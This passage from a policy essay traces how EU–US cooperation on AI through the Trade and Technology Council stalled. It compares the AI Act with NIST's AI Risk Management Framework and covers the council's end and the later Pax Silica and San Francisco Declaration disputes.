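The work on standards produced a little more. By the Luleå meeting, the second expert group had met a short-term objective by mapping each side's involvement in writing AI standards. The mapping was meant to find standards that interested both sides, and the officials had planned to start with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. The ministers did not name any standards of shared interest at Luleå or Leuven.

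The Commission and NIST made clear at their event that the council would not write the standards itself. It could only encourage experts to take part in the bodies that write them, and even this was contentious. Omaar complained that Europe had excluded experts from foreign firms that had contributed to its standards for years.

Cooperation on other standards went better. At Leuven the ministers reported a commonly recognised international standard for charging heavy electric lorries, and joint work by American and European standards bodies on plastics recycling and 3D printing, but no comparable AI standard. A charging plug is easier to standardise than AI because engineers on both sides can agree on what it has to do and check whether it fits.

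## Did the two sides move closer, and why did the work stop?

Both sides finished the drafts they were writing at the time of Paris-Saclay. NIST issued version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The final texts define AI in similar words, but they are no closer than the drafts were on what a company must do. The two sides continued their joint work on AI tools until the spring of 2024, but it had no forum after ministers stopped meeting.

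### The two finished texts

| | AI Act (2024) | AI RMF 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, with fines | Voluntary guidance |
| Who decides which uses are high-risk | Legislators | Each organisation |
| Who checks the system | The provider or an outside body; public authorities can check again later | The organisation, or anyone it chooses to ask |
| Meaning of "AI system" | Close to the OECD's 2023 definition | Adapted from the OECD's 2019 definition and an international standard |
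| Meaning of "risk" | Likelihood and severity of harm | Likelihood and size of consequences, good or bad |

The two texts are closer than they look on who does the testing. The Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out the required check themselves, so the firm in Ohio would test its own program under either text.

The AI RMF lets a firm decide how much risk to accept, whereas under the Act a firm cannot decide that a program that sorts job applications is harmless. An authority can demand to see the firm's technical documentation, order changes to the program or take it off the market. For most violations of these rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

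The firm could still reuse some of its work. NIST published a short table that matches its characteristics of trustworthy AI with those in the OECD Recommendation and the proposed AI Act, which helps firms see where the texts overlap. But the AI RMF is not a harmonised standard, so a firm that has followed it fully still has to show that it meets the EU's requirements.

### A common definition, by way of the OECD

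The clearest case of convergence is the definition of an AI system. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques, from machine learning to statistics. NIST started from the OECD's 2019 definition, which instead describes what a system does: it pursues objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. The European Parliament moved to similar wording in June 2023. The OECD revised its definition that November, and the final Act follows the revised version closely.

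The TTC's experts defined AI systems only in April 2024, after the OECD and the EU's legislators had settled how to define them.

The council may have helped a little behind the scenes, since the two sides had intended to discuss the OECD Recommendation there. But the OECD was the more natural place to agree on a definition, because its members include Japan, Britain and Canada, and the EU's legislators wanted wording that would be widely accepted internationally, as they explain in the Act's preamble.

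### Different directions since adoption

The EU has since become more hesitant about its own rules. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, so companies would have had to comply without the detailed standards they expected. Even on the original timetable, companies would have had only a few months' experience of the rules by late 2026, too little to compare how the EU and US systems treat the same product.

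*Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, had already described this change of mood in Europe. It cited Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, which recommended less regulatory pressure and more money for innovation. However, a delay keeps the duties in the law, so it is not a move to the American model.

The United States moved further in the other direction. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment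 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) is more hopeful and sees the two sides gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they trust each other less. Several of the article's parallels concern other subjects, such as Meta's treatment of teenagers and Google's app store. For AI, the best evidence comes from the American states. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the AI Act also requires such developers to assess and reduce serious risks. But the TTC linked the EU with the federal government, which had no comparable law.

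### The end of the meetings

Ministers met for the sixth and last time in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. According to PISM, the council normally met twice a year, and at least one more meeting should have followed in late 2024 or early 2025. The meetings therefore first lapsed around the time of the American election, before Trump took office. PISM also reports that some Democrats found the council inefficient and that observers expected a review of it if Kamala Harris won, so it might well have shrunk under her too.

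The European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute began their planned dialogue. Officials met in Washington in July 2024 and discussed labelling AI-generated content, public computing power and uses of AI such as weather forecasting. In November both bodies took part in the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. Its tasks now include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which is probably the best-known example of such regulation.

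The council had also failed to prevent a serious dispute while Biden was still president. In January 2025, his administration adopted a framework that restricted exports of advanced AI chips and some AI models. Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), a Paris think tank's study that drew on interviews with people involved in the council, describes how the framework divided the EU. Ten member states, including Germany and France, kept fairly easy access to American technology, while the other seventeen, including Poland, faced tighter limits. The US adopted the framework without first coordinating with the EU through the TTC. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect, but many Europeans remembered it.

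PISM predicted in March 2025 that the council would probably end without anyone abolishing it. Closing it formally would take time, and few voters had heard of it, so the administration could ignore it. By May, Institut Montaigne considered the council "effectively defunct", though neither side had declared it over.

Eighteen months later, Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026), in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, also describe the EU–US council as no longer active. They add that in April 2026 the Commission said it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. The EU still uses a separate Trade and Technology Council with India for their dialogue on AI, so it has not abandoned the format.

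In 2022 officials had asked how to test AI systems. By 2026 Europeans also had to ask whether they would be allowed to use them, because Europe depends on the United States for models, cloud services and hardware, and in June 2026 Washington withdrew access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

### The quarrel over Pax Silica

While the TTC lay idle, the EU joined Pax Silica, an initiative the United States started in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade-press report.

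*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the French described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", and that the Commission called the initiative's declaration a political statement without legal force. Tao writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but the French objection is consistent with what happened next.

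In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. Officials at Paris-Saclay had dealt with similar concerns by planning joint definitions and reserving each side's autonomy. These concerns were harder to resolve in the new pact because its terms could affect what European companies may sell and to whom.

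The fullest account of the dispute is 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Euronews and the *Financial Times*. "Sensitive technologies" covered software, materials and know-how, along with the parts and raw materials needed to make them, and "critical infrastructure" covered ports, transport, energy and digital platforms. Some member states feared, reasonably after the chip framework of January 2025, that Washington could use such broad terms to press its allies into new restrictions, so they wanted more objective criteria.

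The two sides also argued about the word "superintelligence", which researchers normally use for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump wanted it to replace "artificial intelligence", and in September the State Department ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use the new term in all communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The AI Act regulates "AI systems", so an agreement about "super intelligence" could have left it unclear what the EU was agreeing to. The Commission asked for an explanatory note.

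Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Neither the EU nor any of its member states is on the list.

The Commission did not sign partly because the member states did not authorise it to negotiate until 11 November and did not finish their internal coordination in time. According to 凤凰网, American officials still expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week.

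The Europeans got the note they wanted, a footnote in the final text explaining that for some participants "Super Intelligence" means "artificial intelligence". The two governments had once published a joint glossary of AI, but they now needed a footnote to agree on the subject's name. The broad definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure remained.

The declaration shares some of the TTC's weaknesses. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the signatories proposed five working groups but did not specify how they would carry out their commitments. The State Department has announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, more than the TTC's AI work ever had, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

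### Why the work stopped

The council's form may be partly to blame. It could not conclude binding agreements, which made its work easy to abandon in 2025 and, Institut Montaigne argues, kept many of its discussions general. But it still produced a common charging standard for heavy lorries and coordinated export controls against Russia. Carmakers already had a charging protocol that the two sides could build on, and the war made export controls urgent. There was no similar demand for the shared hub/repository of AI metrics, and a treaty would not have created it.

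The council's scope was also arguably too broad and its terms too vague, according to Institut Montaigne. Technical experts from the Commission often met with generalists from the US State Department, and one European official complained that "each session produced politically correct statements, but little substantive progress". Frequent summits created pressure to announce something, while the Commission had few staff and rarely involved technical experts from companies.

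These complaints fit the AI work only in part. The NIST staff who worked on the list of terms were specialists. The complaint about summits fits better, because the experts had the first edition of the list ready for the Luleå meeting and a few more months might have improved it, although they would still have had to wait for the legislators on some terms.

The two sides set such modest goals because their legal systems differ, which also explains some of the delay. In the EU, a test method matters most when a harmonised standard refers to it, and the standards for the AI Act were not ready. A hub built in 2023 would have collected methods before anyone knew which ones European authorities would favour. It could still have been useful to developers, but officials had less reason to hurry.

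The change of president best explains why the work did not resume. As PISM expected, the Trump administration's preference for deregulation clashed with the EU's plans. Scott considers the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 a turning point for European officials, after which even uncontroversial digital cooperation became politically impossible. But the change of president cannot explain why the hub, the risk tracker and the joint tests were still missing in April 2024, when Biden was still in office and sixteen months had passed since the Joint Roadmap.

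The council's defenders would reply that this is the wrong measure, because much of its value lay in regular contact between officials who had hardly known each other. Officials in Brussels told Institut Montaigne that before the TTC, EU and US cooperation on export controls amounted to little more than "grabbing coffee" at other meetings. The council gave the Commission an early warning system for semiconductor shortages, and one European official said the Commission had learned more from the Americans than from European companies. American officials who had seen the EU's platform laws mainly as trade barriers came to recognise some shared aims, such as protecting children online.

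PISM likewise credits the council with much better exchange of information, and counts a unified approach to AI terminology among its limited successes. That second judgment is generous, because the shared list of terms leaves out "risk" and "harm", but the experts steadily improved the list from one edition to the next.

The argument about contact is strong for the years when the council met, but weaker as a claim that the council kept a channel open, because political contact broke down when the EU most needed it. In March 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and the Commission president's head of cabinet travelled to Washington but could not get a meeting with the national security adviser. Technical exchanges on export controls, though, continued into the first months of the new administration.

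Institut Montaigne therefore recommends that agencies work together directly instead of holding broad political meetings twice a year. This would suit AI testing, since engineers can compare two benchmarks without ministers. But the AI Office would have to reach agreement with an American centre whose tasks now include resisting rules like the AI Act.
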